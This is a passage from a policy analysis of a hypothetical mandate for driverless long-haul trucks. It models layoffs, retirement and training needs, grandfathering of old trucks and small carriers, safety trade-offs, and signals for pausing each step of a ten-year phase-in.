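Retirement is steadier. Truckers News' *Trucking faces demographic changes; study suggests what to do about them* reports that baby boomers make up 20.7 percent of drivers and Generation X, born between 1965 and 1980, makes up 40.8 percent. If everyone retires at 67, the last boomers will retire in 2031 and Generation X will retire over the following 16 years, at about 2.6 percent of today's drivers a year. Drivers leaving the labour force because of illness or for other reasons would bring the total closer to 5 percent, so the estimates below use both 5 and 10 percent.

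The boomers' retirement will do little to protect drivers working in 2035 from layoffs, because carriers will need to replace retirees until the automated trucks arrive. ATRI (2025), the same research institute, puts the average driver's age at 47 and urges carriers to recruit younger people, including former foster youth and people with criminal records. Under this law, recruits hired for long-distance work around 2030 would face layoffs a few years later. Carriers should have to tell recruits the phase-in date before they sign up, and public grants for driving schools should steer them towards local work.

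### Running the numbers

The market path starts from the assumption that 1,000 driverless trucks are working long-distance routes by the end of 2027 and that each has replaced two drivers, for a total of 2,000 lost jobs. The slow market uses an adoption speed, κ, of 0.16, the median for technologies that firms adopt. The fast market uses 0.54, the rough estimate for American firms' use of AI.

Aurora's own forecast implies even faster growth. The company expects its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above its late-2026 level, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). Early on a logistic curve, that yearly growth rate implies a κ of about 0.9. But this is one company's forecast from a tiny base, and such rates seldom last.

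The low case assumes few exposed jobs and fast market adoption, so the deadline speeds up adoption the least. The high case assumes many exposed jobs and slow market adoption.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs exposed | 136,000 | 533,000 |
| Market speed κ | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Jobs gone by the end of 2034 without a rule | 54,000 | 6,000 |
| Year the market alone reaches 90 percent | 2039 | 2076 |
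| Peak displacement without a rule | 18,000 a year | 21,000 a year |
| Jobs lost on a single date, 1 January 2035 | 82,000 | 527,000 |

A single compliance date would eliminate between 82,000 and 527,000 jobs in one day, compared with a yearly peak of about 20,000 otherwise. Nearly all would be layoffs, because carriers need their drivers until the last day.

The high case would also face a shortage of trucks. Replacing that many drivers takes about 266,000 vehicles, so manufacturers would have to build 38,000 a year from 2028 to 2034, or 38 times Roush's target rate. Carriers would be right to object that the law required them to buy trucks that did not exist.

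A phase-in could replace the single date with ten equal steps, at the end of each year from 2033 to 2042. The table shows total layoffs if 10 or 5 percent of the remaining drivers leave each year and carriers stop replacing them once the steps begin.

| | Low case, 10% leave | Low case, 5% leave | High case, 10% leave | High case, 5% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 68,000 | 93,000 | 43,000 | 173,000 |
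| Single date | 92,000 | 105,000 | 527,000 | 527,000 |
| Ten steps | 68,000 | 93,000 | 240,000 | 386,000 |

In the low case, the ten steps change almost nothing because the market adopts automated trucks faster than the schedule requires until 2042, and drivers would lose their jobs even without the law.

The size of the loss depends most on the number of exposed jobs, and the largest uncertainty in that number is the share of freight on approved routes. The regulator sets this share through the routes it approves. Raising it from 40 to 90 percent multiplies every job figure by 2.25. Using the larger count of drivers instead of the smaller one multiplies every job figure by about 1.7, and halving the departure rate multiplies layoffs under the ten steps by 1.6.

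The number of layoffs the rule causes depends on how fast carriers would adopt automated trucks without it. With 533,000 exposed jobs and a 10 percent departure rate, the ten steps add almost 200,000 layoffs in a slow market. In a fast market, carriers would lay off about 268,000 drivers without the law, and the steps would add almost none.

The Teamsters could reasonably ask why a government should require automated trucks when it could just allow them. If the trucks are good and cheap, carriers will buy them anyway. If they are expensive or unreliable, a mandate would eliminate jobs by forcing carriers to buy them. The justification for a mandate has to be the safety of other road users, which carriers have too little reason to consider. Without strong evidence that automated trucks prevent crashes, the union has the better argument.

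### Which routes first

The draft keeps the ten steps and defines each as a tenth of the freight that human drivers still carry when the steps begin. The layoffs in the table are for the high case, with either 10 or 5 percent of drivers leaving each year. The last column assumes that half the laid-off drivers need a six-month course and that each training place can serve two people a year.

| Steps | Routes added | Most layoffs in one year | Training places needed first |
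|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 to 2035 | Dry, flat motorways with several years of driverless records, such as those in Texas | 11,000 to 32,000 | 2,700 to 8,000 |
| 2036 to 2039 | Other main routes without regular snow or steep grades | 32,000 to 43,000 | 8,000 to 10,700 |
| 2040 to 2042 | Routes with snow, ice or mountain grades | 48,000 to 51,000 | 12,000 to 12,700 |

Because each step takes effect on a single day, half of the trainees would still wait six months to start. Letting everyone start at once would require twice as many places. In the final year, about 25,000 drivers would need training, two-thirds of the number of dislocated workers the federal training programme served in programme year 2024. Course places should therefore be available near the drivers' homes before the government confirms a step.

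Many of the rest could move to other truck-driving jobs. In the high case, about 1.7 million drivers stay outside the rule, and if a tenth of them leave each year, carriers have about 170,000 vacancies to fill. Under the phase-in, layoffs in the worst year would equal up to 30 percent of those vacancies. If the rule took full effect on a single date, layoffs would equal three years' worth. These figures rest on projections that assume no law like this one, and each laid-off driver who takes a local job leaves one fewer for newcomers.

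Starting with the easiest roads helps drivers as well as engineers, since long-distance drivers can switch to routes the rule does not yet cover. But some would switch several times and lose their jobs at the last step, when they are older.

The draft applies each step to truckload carriers and to carriers that combine small shipments at the same time. Carriers that combine small shipments run regular trips between their own terminals, which are easier to certify. But the National Academies also report that drivers on these trips have more predictable schedules and time at home than truckload drivers do, so starting with the easiest trips would remove the better jobs first.

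Workers would want larger early steps to even out the layoffs, while safety advocates would want smaller ones to limit the harm if the trucks turned out to be dangerous. Equal steps are a compromise, and they can't be back-loaded without changing the law.

### Old trucks and small carriers

A truck registered before the bill was introduced could keep its driver until the truck was ten years old. This grandfathering would protect drivers directly, because each old truck would still need one. The age limit would avoid the open-ended exemption that the logging-device rule gave trucks built before 2000. The cut-off should be the day the bill was introduced, not the day it passed, because carriers might otherwise rush to buy ordinary trucks while the bill was being debated.

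Small carriers would object that they can't afford the trucks. Their objection is reasonable, since long-distance truckload freight was spread among more than 43,000 firms in 2017 and the largest held only a small share of revenue. Giving small carriers two more years would help, but larger carriers could pass loads to them, or split into small firms, to avoid the earlier deadline. Counting every truck that works under a carrier's contract towards that carrier's size would prevent most of this.

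Owner-operators, who drive a truck they own or lease, stand to lose both a job and an investment. They and other firms without employees earned about 20 percent of American trucking revenue in 2022. The draft would let each owner-operator who was in business when the law passed keep driving on approved routes. Nobody could sell or inherit this right, so it would disappear as the holders retired. If every self-employed driver in the high case qualified, the number of exposed jobs would fall from 533,000 to about 420,000.

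Carriers of every size would also worry about price. If only one or two suppliers were certified, the mandate would let them charge almost anything, so no step of the phase-in should begin until at least three suppliers compete on the routes it adds.

### Does the delay cost lives?

Safety advocates who trust the trucks would object to waiting until 2042. If exposed drivers die at the average rate for their occupation, the full rule would prevent about 190 driver deaths a year in the high case. Compared with a single date in 2035, phasing the rule in over ten steps would forgo about 3.5 years of that benefit, or roughly 665 lives. Valued at $13 million each, close to the figure American transport officials use, the loss is $8.6 billion.

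If 10 percent of drivers leave each year, the stepped schedule also avoids 287,000 layoffs. At 1.3 years of average pay each, that is worth $22 billion to the drivers, so the slower schedule looks better. If 5 percent leave, the saving is only $11 billion, and the costs and benefits of the slower schedule nearly balance. Neither figure includes the effect of having more drivers looking for work at once after a single deadline, which favours the stepped schedule, or deaths outside the truck, which could favour a faster one.

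In the first comparison, the single date would be better if automated trucks also prevented about 300 deaths a year among other road users. Nobody yet knows whether they would. The 150-million-mile record would give a first indication before the government had to commit to the later steps.

### Signals for pausing or speeding up

The law should specify in advance which results would move the next step. The thresholds below are judgements, except for the crash counts, which are calculated.

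| Signal | Pause the next step if | Bring it forward if |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per 60 million automated miles | 33 or more | 15 or fewer |
| Drivers from the last step still out of work after six months | More than 20 percent | Fewer than 5 percent |
| Average wait for a training place | More than three months | Less than one month |

The crash thresholds are based on the assumption that trucks with human drivers would have 24 injury crashes over the same distance on the same routes. If automated trucks were as safe, the chance of 33 or more injury crashes would be less than 5 percent. If they were twice as dangerous, they would reach that threshold about 99 percent of the time. In a shorter trial of 15 million miles, the expected number would be 6 and the matching threshold 11, and trucks twice as dangerous would avoid a pause about a third of the time.

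Unemployment claims are the quickest sign that drivers are losing work, but they can mislead. Most owner-operators can't claim. In most states benefits stop after 26 weeks, so a fall in claims may mean only that drivers' benefits have run out. The second signal should therefore also use payroll and tax records, even though they arrive later.

Someone also has a reason to distort each signal. Truck makers benefit when crashes go unreported, so the crash count should come from police and hospital records. Carriers that want a delay could concentrate their layoffs in a short period to raise the number of unemployed drivers, although no single carrier is large enough to change a national figure much. A pause should last at most a year, unless the next set of results also justifies one, so that carriers keep preparing. If a step is moved earlier, drivers should still get at least a year's notice.

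A pause triggered by crashes has to suspend the trucks' certificates, so that they stop running without a driver. A pause triggered by job losses would suspend only the legal requirement, and carriers could keep buying automated trucks. It would protect many drivers if carriers automate slowly without the requirement, but hardly any if they automate quickly anyway. Protecting drivers then would take a limit on how quickly carriers may automate, which is a different law from the one in this example.
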